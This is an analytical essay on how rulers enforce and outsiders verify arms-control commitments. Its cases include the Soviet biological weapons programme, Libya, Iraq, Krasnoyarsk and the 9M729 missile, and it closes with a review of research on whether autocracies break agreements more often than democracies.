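This account depends on Alibek's memory and makes him look good. If it is accurate, nobody needed to disobey Gorbachev openly. Someone between the drafters and his desk changed the order so that officials could comply with it whether they stopped the work or continued it. A leader signing dozens of papers a day could easily have missed one sentence, or he may have asked for it himself.

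### Unable or unwilling

Hoffman's 2011 lecture lists nine possible reasons why Gorbachev did not end the programme. Some suggest that he could not: he did not know the details, the military promised to shut it down and did not, and his power was fading after 1989. Others suggest that he did not think ending it was worthwhile. He cared more about nuclear weapons, he had a reputation as a peacemaker to protect, and he may have wanted something in reserve against Ronald Reagan's planned missile defences.

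Gorbachev's weakness best explains the last two years. Leitenberg points out that in 1990 and 1991 Gorbachev was dealing with the end of the Warsaw Pact, food shortages, Baltic demands for independence and Yeltsin's challenge to his power. He had turned to hardliners for support, and some of them tried to overthrow him in August 1991. Confronting the army and the KGB over a programme that the public knew nothing about would have been risky.

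But Gorbachev had been much stronger in 1986 and 1987, when he was overruling the military on other matters. Within months of taking office he received a plan for a Soviet version of Reagan's missile defences, but he never built it. He later gave up whole classes of missiles and tens of thousands of tanks, so he could presumably have closed some laboratories too.

The comparison with the missile agreements is somewhat unfair to Gorbachev. He did not have to take the army's word on missiles, because American inspectors and satellites would have caught a general who kept forbidden ones. He also had scientists outside the military, such as the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, to tell him that Reagan's missile defence system would not work. In biology, the scientists best placed to advise him had themselves proposed the weapons programme. Even Velikhov had trouble with military secrecy. In February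 1987 he suggested showing Americans a laser test site to disprove claims about Soviet missile defences. Hardliners objected that the lasers were so outdated that the visitors would not believe what they saw. The Central Committee refused within five days, and the visit did not happen until July 1989.

Gorbachev most likely chose not to order a stop while he could still have withstood the consequences, and by the time foreign pressure made stopping worthwhile, the consequences would have been worse. His case is a poor test of whether an autocrat can enforce restraint by command, because he never clearly gave the command. He also seems not to have checked whether his officials were keeping their promises to him.

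### Yeltsin's order

Boris Yeltsin clearly ordered an end to the biological weapons programme. He was not an autocrat then, since Russian voters had elected him in June 1991, but he had inherited the army and Biopreparat largely intact from one of the most closed autocracies in the world. In early 1992, under American pressure, he admitted that the Soviet programme had existed. He promised the American and British leaders that he would abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, and on 11 April he banned the work by decree.

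The officers had advised Yeltsin in January to continue the program. He left them in their posts, and Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general he had promised to remove, headed the commission he created to supervise the change. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin assumed that a decree would be enough.

By August the British and American governments believed that part of the work was continuing. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, quotes a private letter to the Russian foreign minister from his British counterpart, Douglas Hurd, and Lawrence Eagleburger of the US State Department. They wrote that scientists were preparing for industrial production of a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics. They said this was happening without Yeltsin's knowledge, which may have been their real opinion or a polite way of letting him correct it.

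Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, admitted that his ministry did not know what Biopreparat was doing. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he told Urban. "So what can we do?" The ministry had by then told the United Nations that Pasechnik's old institute had taken part in the offensive programme, but when Urban visited the institute in December, Pasechnik's successor as director denied it.

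Pasechnik attributed some of the resistance to inertia. His former colleagues had well-paid jobs and saw no reason to change them, and after years of secrecy their institutes would have struggled to compete in the civilian market.

Hoffman's summary of his book, *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, says Yeltsin's generals subverted him, while Leitenberg calls him inept and uninterested. Yeltsin's later conduct supports Leitenberg. In October 1993 he got the army to shell the Russian parliament, so he could make reluctant generals obey when his own survival was at stake. But that crisis left him indebted to them, and he had even less reason afterwards to confront them over laboratories.

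The results also differed between parts of the programme. The United States and the European Union paid to convert the Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture sites to civilian work, and the access they gained by doing so convinced them that the conversion was real. The three main military laboratories, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg, never opened to foreign inspectors, although Russia had promised access in the Trilateral Statement of September 1992. Yeltsin's ban covered all of these sites, but outsiders can confirm that it was carried out only at those they could enter. The funding probably also encouraged compliance, since Biopreparat's institutes were running out of money.

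Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence what its military laboratories do today. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* records that the Russian government denies having biological weapons or doing illegal work on them. Since Vladimir Putin became president, officials have also claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, contradicting Yeltsin's admission. In 2012 Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the new technologies that Russia should develop, and he never clarified what he meant. Since 2021 the US State Department has assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme. That is an intelligence judgement, and American intelligence has been wrong about biological weapons before. But more than three decades after Yeltsin's order, Russia still cannot show that its army obeyed it.

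### Libya's renunciation

Muammar Gaddafi's order to stop was carried out much more fully. On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment and documents to Tennessee, and a ship took away far more in March. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs under international supervision.

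Gaddafi's officials had little chance to evade the decision. The nuclear programme was small and depended on imported parts, so foreign experts could compare what they found with what the smugglers had sold. The experts also took the most important equipment out of the country within weeks, which left Libya's scientists with nothing to work with even if they wanted to defy the policy.

Gaddafi was also giving up less than he seemed to be, because Libya had never come close to building a nuclear weapon. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2016 book *Unclear Physics* examines why Libya and Iraq both failed to build one. In return, Gaddafi expected the United States to lift its sanctions and stop treating him as an enemy, which it would do only if it believed he was really giving up the program.

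Gaddafi's renunciation of chemical weapons was incomplete. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new government declared several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that he had never reported. Inspectors had worked in Libya for years without finding them. Gaddafi may have kept the shells deliberately, or the army may have kept them without telling him.

### Saddam's secret destruction

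In the summer of 1991 the Iraqi leadership ordered officials to destroy most of the chemical and biological weapons and missiles that it had not declared to the UN, and they largely did so. This is probably the best evidence that a feared dictator can get weapons destroyed by ordering it. But Iraq destroyed them in secret, without inspectors or proper records, to avoid admitting that it had lied in its first declarations.

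*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the problem that the secrecy caused. The UN would lift sanctions only if it believed Iraq had disarmed. If Iraq went on denying its past programmes, inspectors would find gaps in its account and the sanctions would stay in place. But each new admission would prove that the previous account had been false, giving inspectors more reason to doubt the new one. By 1995 Iraq had disclosed most of what it had done, but hardly anyone believed it had disclosed everything.

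A simple example shows why searching could not easily clear Iraq. Suppose inspectors think it 50% likely that weapons remain, and a search would find such weapons 30% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

Five independent searches would bring it down to about 14%. But searches are not independent if the government is good at hiding things, so people who already believed Iraq was good at hiding things had little reason to revise their view. Nobody would have needed these calculations if inspectors had watched the destruction in 1991.

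Iraqi officials added to the suspicion that Iraq still had banned weapons, partly because they feared Saddam. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion learned that scientists carrying out his order to destroy anthrax had dumped it near one of his palaces in 1991. The scientists never told the UN where, because they were afraid of what Saddam would do if he found out. This left a gap in Iraq's accounts of its anthrax that looked like a hidden stock.

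By late 2002 Saddam wanted to show that he was complying, and his officials argued over what to disclose. American intelligence intercepted one officer telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, played the recording to the UN Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of concealment. Historians who later studied captured Iraqi records for the US military concluded that the officers had been trying to comply, by clearing out leftovers from old programmes. Ten years earlier, the same conversation probably would have been evidence of concealment.

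An older explanation is that Saddam did not want everyone to believe him. He told his American interrogators in 2004 that he had feared Iran more than the United States, and many analysts think he left some doubt about his weapons to deter an Iranian attack. If so, he wanted Washington to believe one thing and Tehran another, and could not give clear proof to either. This explanation is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's account, because a ruler who is unsure whether he wants people to believe him will not force his officials to produce convincing evidence.

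A country that destroys weapons in secret can still convince inspectors later, as South Africa did. Its government, which only the white minority could vote out, dismantled six nuclear bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and admitted to them only in 1993. It then opened its sites and uranium production records to inspectors, who found that the figures broadly matched. President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, and he had not spent the previous two years giving inspectors contradictory accounts, as Saddam had.

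### How Nixon's order was carried out

When officials carried out President Nixon's order to give up biological and toxin weapons, American and foreign journalists watched them destroy agents and munitions, according to Zilinskas. The National Cancer Institute took over laboratories at Fort Detrick.

Apart from the president's powers, the order had the advantage of being public. A scientist at Fort Detrick could read in a newspaper that further weapons work was forbidden. Soviet institute directors in 1990 never received the decree that was supposed to govern them. A government that denies having a programme can hardly announce that it is ending it, so secrecy makes a violation harder to stop.

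But not everyone carried out Nixon's order either. The CIA had stored about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom with the army at Fort Detrick. In 1970, when the army was about to destroy its own stocks, a CIA chemist, Nathan Gordon, had the agency's toxin moved to a laboratory in Washington. He told a Senate committee in 1975 that he had thought the president's order applied only to the Defense Department, and that the material was hard to make and might be useful for research. Richard Helms, who had been the CIA's director, testified that he had told his staff to get rid of it, but he had never put the instruction in writing.

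A Soviet laboratory director would have understood Gordon's reasons. Gordon had valuable material, an order that he could read narrowly, and superiors who did not check. But he kept only a few grams, and an internal inquiry found them after five years. Senators could then question him and Helms in public. A Soviet official who discovered that Biopreparat was ignoring an order had no equivalent body to report this to. That difference may matter more than how obedient the American and Soviet scientists were.

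### When a command is enough

A ruler who orders a secret programme to stop faces what economists call a principal–agent problem, because he has to rely on a manager who knows more than he does and may want something different. Foreign governments are in a similar position towards the ruler. Much like a ruler tempted to cheat, the manager has reason to continue unless the penalty is heavy enough and discovery likely enough to deter him. An autocrat can make the penalty very heavy but cannot easily make discovery likely, because stopping people from speaking freely also keeps news from him.

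A heavier penalty can even make discovery less likely, because a subordinate who expects terrible punishment for an honest mistake will hide it, as the Iraqi scientists did with the anthrax. A ruler may therefore have simple orders obeyed quickly but get very poor information about anything complicated. Brezhnev's officials acted on even a hint from him, but when Gorbachev needed to know what they had built, he got poor information in Zaikov's memorandum.

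A ruler who still denies that a weapons programme exists also has trouble carrying out a threat to punish those who continue it. Gorbachev could not have publicly punished a general for breaking the treaty without admitting that the country had been breaking it. He could have quietly moved the general to another job, but this would have done little to deter others. Yeltsin did not have this excuse, because he had already admitted the violation and could have dismissed people openly.

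The number of sites also matters, because the more there are, the less likely it is that all of them will obey an order to stop. Suppose each site obeys with probability 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 77% with five sites but only 13% with 40, roughly the number that Biopreparat ran. Real sites are not independent, because they answer to the same head. If the head supports the order, most sites will probably obey, but if the head is someone like Kalinin, many may ignore it. Replacing the head may therefore do more to stop the programme than sending an order to every site.

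Libya had most of the conditions that make a ruler's order effective: a small programme, foreigners who could see and remove the equipment, and a ruler who gained only if those foreigners believed him. There are too few cases to tell which condition mattered most. Wanting to be believed was not enough by itself, since Yeltsin needed Western goodwill in 1992 at least as much as Gaddafi did in 2003. Saddam's orders did get weapons destroyed, but they gave outsiders no evidence of it.

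In these cases, access for outside inspectors could inform the ruler as well as his partners. A leader who sincerely wants to stop but does not trust his generals has his own reason to let inspectors in, because they might find out what his subordinates would not tell him. But they might also show foreigners how little he controls, and an autocrat whose rivals are waiting for signs of weakness may prefer not to find out whether he was obeyed.

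## What happens after a violation is exposed

An exposed violator loses only its secrecy unless somebody acts on the exposure. In a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that his government was neglecting this problem. Officials were debating how to detect secret Soviet nuclear tests under a proposed test ban, and Iklé asked what the United States would do if it detected one.

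### Why detection alone does not deter

In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) sets out the argument that a government will cheat even when it expects others to find out, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction. Iklé expected political and economic sanctions to worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also thought sanctions would be hard to keep up, because the injured country usually has other business with the violator that it does not want to risk. He had little faith in world opinion because he thought people forgot too quickly.

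That left military responses, which Iklé divided into two kinds. In a restorative response, the injured country builds whatever it would have built without the agreement. He thought this would deter very little, because the cheat would see the bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if it had never signed. But the injured country has to pay for the extra weapons and risk a faster arms race, so the violator may not believe the threat. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), an earlier study for the RAND Corporation, makes the same case.

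Iklé's point changes the calculation given earlier, in which a ruler gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if someone catches him. Suppose the others respond only with probability r once they have detected the violation, and he otherwise keeps his gain. Cheating then pays when

p × r < G / (G + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, a ruler will cheat if the chance of being caught (p) times the chance of a serious response once caught (r) is below the threshold, which is still 20%. A ruler who is 90% sure of being caught will therefore cheat if he puts the chance of a serious response at 20%, because 0.9 × 0.2 is only 18%. Better satellites and more inspectors raise p but not r.

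Iklé's remark about heads and tails needs qualifying, because a restorative response can still hurt the violator. It takes away whatever the agreement was worth to him, including the other side's restraint if he wanted it. He loses nothing only if he never valued the agreement.

Roberts adds that most violations of a worldwide treaty threaten only a few of its members, so the rest have little reason to help enforce it. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. This difficulty matters more now than it did when Iklé wrote about two superpowers.

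### Private protests to Gorbachev

Hoffman notes that President George H. W. Bush did not bring up biological weapons when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a few weeks after Pasechnik defected.

The documents suggest that Britain and the United States first protested jointly on 14 May 1990, though Leitenberg told Congress it was in mid-March. Alexander Bessmertnykh, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, took detailed notes of what the British and American ambassadors told him that day, and Zaikov's memorandum to Gorbachev is dated the next day. Shevardnadze's talking points for August, *Biological weapons*, mention American questions "in May and July" but none earlier. Leitenberg's own University of Maryland slides also give May. March may be when the two governments agreed on what they believed.

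The United States and Britain then kept raising the programme with Soviet leaders. On 17 May 1990 Baker handed Shevardnadze a paper on it during a drive outside Moscow. Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Thatcher did so in Moscow a few days later. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen approaches by senior officials between May 1990 and July 1991.

All of these were private. According to the slides, the two governments told Moscow that they wanted to settle the matter without public discussion, because they were afraid of weakening Gorbachev. They also wanted many other things from him. The file list in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990* (2016) shows that Thatcher's briefing for her meeting with him covered 16 subjects, including German reunification, Lithuania and the future of American forces in Europe. Biological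 weapons were sixth on the list. Iklé had predicted that an injured country would hesitate to endanger "long-term policies which seem more promising", and seeking a peaceful end to the Cold War was such a policy.

The US government had publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC, in reports to Congress every year since 1984 (Dybvik 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*). But the allies kept Pasechnik's evidence secret, and that evidence would have made the charge much harder to dismiss.

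The two governments may not have realized that keeping quiet left the reply to the people they were accusing. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission wrote the Soviet answer to the May protest, and Alibek took it to the Foreign Ministry. Karpov, the deputy minister who had lost the argument over Sverdlovsk that January, told Alibek he knew that "none of what is written here is true", but he had no public evidence to use against the people who wrote it. By 1990 Soviet newspapers were printing things that would have been unthinkable five years earlier, and a public accusation might have given officials like Karpov some allies.

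Shevardnadze denied everything in the August talking points, but under pressure he also offered visits to any site the Americans had named and invited American scientists to work there. He probably thought Biopreparat could clean up the sites before the visits. The two sides spent months negotiating the length of visits, the size of the team, vaccinations and what counted as a site.

In January 1991 a joint team finally visited four Biopreparat institutes, all of which Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. At Vector, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. Staff at Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad said that a machine for milling dried microbes was for grinding salt. The visitors found no weapon, but they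 left more suspicious than before.

Moscow also asked for visits in return, though Britain had opposed this. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had belonged to the weapons programme that Nixon closed. The team saw derelict bunkers and filling lines and announced that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. The claim was weak, but it turned the investigation of the Soviet Union into a dispute between the two countries.

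### The Trilateral process, 1992–1996

Yeltsin's admission put the American and British governments in a better position to negotiate with Russia. In September 1992, after two days of talks in Moscow, the three countries issued the Trilateral Statement. Its text, in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), records that Russia had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. Russia also agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling, interviews and recording.

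The Statement's wording was weaker on military laboratories, which mattered most. It made visits to military sites one of nine subjects that the three governments handed to working groups, and any visits would have to be reciprocal. Leitenberg nevertheless describes the Statement as a commitment to open the military laboratories. American officials were still optimistic. One told Dybvik that the talks had strengthened his view that "the Russian military was responsive to civilian direction".

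Only one working group ever met, twice in 1994, according to the minister's answers in Hansard (1999). The civilian visits went somewhat better and had covered five sites by January 1994 (Hansard, 1994). The first was Pasechnik's institute in November 1992, where Yeltsin had ordered a Russian inquiry. The British and American observers asked all the questions while the Russian investigators watched and then concluded that nothing improper was going on.

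At three of the other sites, the teams found large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for filling weapons, all dating from after 1975. But Russia defined a site by its legal ownership, so the teams had to give up one of their other visits to enter a separately owned factory next door, even if it shared a fence and a power supply with the site they were inspecting.

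An attempt to enforce the BWC against Russia made it harder to add inspections to the treaty. Russian teams visited three American sites and one British one in early 1994. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Word of the visits spread through the American drug industry, whose hostility to inspections contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol for the treaty.

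The slides describe how the process collapsed. Russian negotiators insisted on agreeing on definitions and rules before anyone could visit a military site, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The Defence Ministry and the successors to the Military-Industrial Commission reversed whatever Russian diplomats conceded. By 1996 Yeltsin had told President Bill Clinton to stop bothering him about it. Leitenberg blames Russia for the collapse, and he is mostly right, but the last step in the process was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, and the US secretary of state never replied to it.

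In all this time the Western governments never found a penalty they were willing to use. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told Urban in early 1993 that beyond political pressure their options were "limited". Stopping aid would have hurt Yeltsin, whose rivals were worse, and would have left weapons scientists unpaid. In April 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the BWC, but this held up American funding for securing and dismantling Russian weapons facilities, which was work the United States wanted done.

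### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1989, the year before the first joint protest over biological weapons, the United States got the Soviet Union to back down over a different violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. Because a large radar deep inside a country could help guide such defences, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Soviet planners had chosen the site largely because building on permafrost further north would have cost more.

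The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own new radars in Greenland and Britain, and in 1987 it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped work in Britain. The Reagan administration refused the trade and told Moscow in 1988 that it would sign no treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 Shevardnadze agreed to dismantle it without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an open violation.

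Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, examined the Krasnoyarsk radar alongside Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. Of the four cases, only Krasnoyarsk ended both peacefully and in compliance. They give much of the credit to six years of American persistence, and they think that America's allies, who doubted the radar was serious, would have wavered if they had been parties to the treaty.

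The case also directly supports Iklé. The treaty's American negotiators had thought an illegal radar unlikely because detection was almost certain. Soviet leaders also expected detection, but they built the radar anyway because they assumed the American response would be tolerable.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing such a missile. The United States did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and it never published its evidence in full, presumably to protect its sources.

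In 2018, American intelligence said that Russia had flown the 9M729 missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and had separately flown it a shorter distance from a truck. Each test looked legal by itself. Russia first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant, then said the missile's range was 480 km. In January 2019, it displayed a launcher and the missile's canister near Moscow. The Americans did not attend, because a missile's range cannot be determined by looking at it.

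Russia also accused the United States of violations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. By December 2018 all the NATO allies had endorsed the American charge against Russia. The United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Two weeks later the United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km, two and a half times the range Russia had declared.

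### What made the difference

Gorbachev was in power both when the Soviet Union gave up the radar and when it lied about its biological weapons. Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation in October 1989, then denied the biological weapons program to Baker ten months later. The same men handled both cases with the same broad aims, so something else must explain the different outcomes. The radar was the size of a large building and could not be moved, and Soviet officials had shown it to visiting members of the US Congress in 1987. It was also unfinished, so the army lost little by giving it up. The United States had also tied the radar to a treaty Gorbachev badly wanted, which it never did with the biological weapons.

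The 9M729 missile was harder to see than the radar, but that probably did not decide the outcome, because the American government was sure of its facts by 2014. The violator had become less interested in keeping the agreement. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the treaty barred Russia from having missiles that China and other neighbours could build freely, so threatening to end it put little pressure on him. By 2018 the Trump administration did not much mind losing the treaty either, because it also kept American missiles of this kind out of Asia while China deployed hundreds.

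The United States might have deterred Russia before 2014 by threatening a punitive response, such as deploying new missiles in Europe, but the Obama administration wanted to save the treaty and U.S. allies did not want the missiles. No one knows whether the threat would have worked.

### The charge that democracies look away

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that failures like these are built into arms control. Under his "arms control paradox", which Koch and colleagues quote, worthwhile agreements are "achievable only between states who do not need them", because states hostile enough to need a treaty will not give up weapons that matter to them.

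Keith Payne co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute that is sceptical of arms control. In the foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), he writes that Washington values negotiations as a way of improving relations. He argues that officials avoid confronting violators "to protect the process", because a confrontation would endanger the negotiations, and that they go on observing agreements the other side has abandoned. Dodge wants a designated team inside the government to argue against each proposed agreement. Koch and colleagues want governments to decide before signing which violations are likely and how they would respond.

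This criticism fits the Trilateral process well. It also fits the interwar record, since Britain and France had tired of enforcing German disarmament by 1927. Violators have also learned to exploit this reluctance to enforce agreements. When officials in the Carter and Reagan administrations asked about Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Foreign Ministry told them they were harming the BWC and destroying détente.

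But the institute's own study of Krasnoyarsk shows that the American government refused for six years to ignore the violation and got what it wanted without giving up arms control. Koch and colleagues also concede that their four cases all involve violations, which makes enforcement look more hopeless than it may be. Gray's paradox, meanwhile, makes little allowance for changing relations. The 1987 missile treaty removed weapons that both sides had considered important only a few years earlier.

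The bombing of Iraq in December 1998 is evidence against another assumption the critics tend to make, that a stronger response would have achieved more. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq because Saddam had obstructed inspectors, and Koch and colleagues judge that the bombing was counterproductive. The inspectors left just before it and did not return for almost four years, during which outsiders knew less about Iraq's weapons than at any time since 1991.

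Quiet persistence worked better with Biopreparat. The visits of 1991 to 1994 confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said and helped persuade Yeltsin to admit the violation. Some of the equipment at Obolensk disappeared, though Russia's lack of money may be part of the reason. The later aid programmes kept the civilian institutes open to foreigners. A public denunciation in 1990 could easily have prevented the visits. It might also have damaged the negotiations over Germany, which mattered more to the allies.

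This defence is convincing for 1990 and 1991 but much less so for the years after 1992. By then Yeltsin had confessed, so the allies had no secret left to protect, and Russia needed Western money. The allies could have made some of that money conditional on access to the three military laboratories. Yeltsin might have failed to deliver that access, but they would have found that out sooner.

### Present accusations

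The State Department still publishes a compliance report every year. In the April 2025 edition, it repeated its charge that Russia is violating the BWC and made the same charge against North Korea. It said it could not establish whether China had eliminated the biological weapons programme it is thought to have had. It also accused Russia of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly by using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. China and Russia reject these findings.

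In January 2023, the United States declared Russia in breach of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, for refusing inspections. Russia blamed Western travel restrictions and American support for Ukraine, and suspended its participation a month later. The United States called the suspension invalid and responded by withholding data and refusing inspections itself, a restorative measure in Iklé's sense. Russia did not reverse course before the treaty expired in February 2026.

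Russia has responded to accusations about biological weapons mainly by making its own. In 2022 it alleged that the United States was running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and became the first country to use the BWC's procedure for complaining to the Security Council. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The United States has never filed such a complaint about the Soviet or Russian programme. Moscow could have vetoed an investigation at any time since 1975.

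## Whether autocracies break agreements more often than democracies

Autocracies ran nearly all the secret programmes described so far, but this does not show that they cheat more often than democracies, because they may have had more enemies trying to catch them. Comparing rates would require a count of the agreements each kind of government has made and broken, including the breaches nobody found, and no such count exists. Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, say that nobody has systematically investigated even the wider question of whether autocracies comply less with international rules. Political scientists have mostly studied related questions: whose threats other governments believe, who keeps treaties in general, and who tries to build nuclear weapons.

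### Audience costs

The main reason to expect democracies to keep their word comes from a theory about threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which is the political damage at home from failing to do what he said he would. This damage grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

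Audience costs, the penalties a leader's public imposes if he backs down from a public threat, make threats believable. Suppose a leader would lose 3 units more from a war than from quietly giving way. If his public would punish a retreat by 5 units, he would rather fight than retreat once he has publicly threatened war. A leader who did not intend to fight would be reckless to make such a threat, so other governments take it seriously. If the punishment were only 1 unit, he would lose little by bluffing, and other governments would know that. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and Fearon expects that side to be the democracy.

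Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue that citizens who care about their country's reputation are less likely to re-elect a leader who breaks an international commitment. They cite several studies that found fewer violations by democratic leaders. Elected leaders may also face courts that enforce a treaty as domestic law and opposition parties that would gain from exposing a breach.

However, an audience can punish only what it knows about. Everyone can see a leader retreat in a crisis, but a government that secretly breaks a treaty tries to hide it. For secret violations, a free press may therefore matter more than elections. Foreign governments can also keep a breach quiet, as Britain and the United States did for Gorbachev in 1990.

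The public may also not care much about consistency. Researchers who looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 found hardly any clear examples. Leaders seldom made unambiguous commitments, and people at home cared more about whether they liked the policy than whether the leader had kept his word. If voters dislike an agreement, a leader may even gain by breaking it.

### Autocrats whose colleagues can remove them

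Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, argued in 2008 that the theory underestimates how insecure most autocrats are, because their colleagues can often remove them even when voters cannot. The threat of removal works only if members of the elite can discuss it without the leader's secret police finding out, and expect to keep their own positions afterwards. Foreigners must also be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

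Khrushchev's fall in 1964 met these conditions. He had no police force of his own, and the plotters waited until they were sure the KGB would cooperate. Nearly all the top officials kept their jobs afterwards. Western newspapers had been reporting for years that his position was insecure. A personalist ruler, by contrast, runs the security services himself and fills the top posts with people who would lose power if he did.

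Weeks tested the argument on military disputes between states from 1946 to 1999. She measured how often a threatened state responded with military action of its own, on the assumption that governments are less likely to resist a threat they believe. When she treated all autocracies as one group, democracies met less resistance. When she separated the types, and allowed for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, most of the democratic advantage disappeared:

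| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target responded with military action |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | About 27% |
| Party regime | About 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

The figure for military regimes is too uncertain to distinguish from the 27% above it. Monarchs who rule alone, as the Shah of Iran did, also seemed to meet more resistance, but that result was not statistically significant.

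These figures concern threats, and they measure credibility only indirectly, since a target may also give in because it is weak or cares little about the issue. They are even weaker evidence about secret violations. Weeks points out that a leader can hardly hide a retreat from his own inner circle, even without a free press. But the inner circle may have approved a secret violation itself, in which case it has no reason to punish him for it. The Soviet Union of 1971 was a party regime whose senior figures could have removed Brezhnev, which puts it among the governments whose threats were about as credible as a democracy's. Its Central Committee nevertheless approved the expansion of the biological weapons programme.

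### Treaties and nuclear programmes

*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014) covers treaties in general. Chyzh models the decision to sign together with the decision to comply, because a government's willingness to sign depends partly on whether it expects to comply and on what it expects of the other side. She finds that autocracies in which one person dominates a ruling party, which she calls "bosses", are more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. Other autocracies differ little from democracies or not at all.

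Chyzh also finds that governments of every type are more likely to sign agreements with a boss than with a democracy, but less likely to comply with them. They may expect him to cheat and see no reason to restrain themselves. If so, a boss's poor reputation makes his partners more likely to break agreements too, and some breaches on both sides result from the pairing of the two governments rather than from either one alone.

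Evidence about nuclear weapons is more relevant to arms control. In *Making it Personal*, a draft of an article published two years later, Way and Weeks (2012) studied which governments tried to build them between 1946 and 2009. For most of the period, they measured personal rule with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favour. By this measure, Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers but Khrushchev was not.

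Way and Weeks used two lists of nuclear weapons programmes. On the first, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of the years observed, compared with 2.7% for other governments. On the second, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. After Way and Weeks allowed for differences such as national wealth, military resources and the number of neighbouring states, the odds were about five to six times higher for personalist regimes.

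Part of that gap exists because such regimes are slow to build weapons. Libya tried for more than thirty years to build a bomb and never succeeded, and each of those years counts toward the gap. Way and Weeks therefore ran separate comparisons that looked only at when programmes started. In one of these, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as other governments to start a programme in a given year. But the lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, so a few different decisions could have changed the estimate considerably. The final version, Way and Weeks (2014), reaches the same general conclusion that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

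A personalist ruler may seek nuclear weapons because he fears his own army. A strong conventional army might protect him from foreigners, but its generals might also overthrow him. A nuclear programme gives the new military power to scientists, who are less able to do so. He also has few colleagues who can object to the expense or to the sanctions that may follow.

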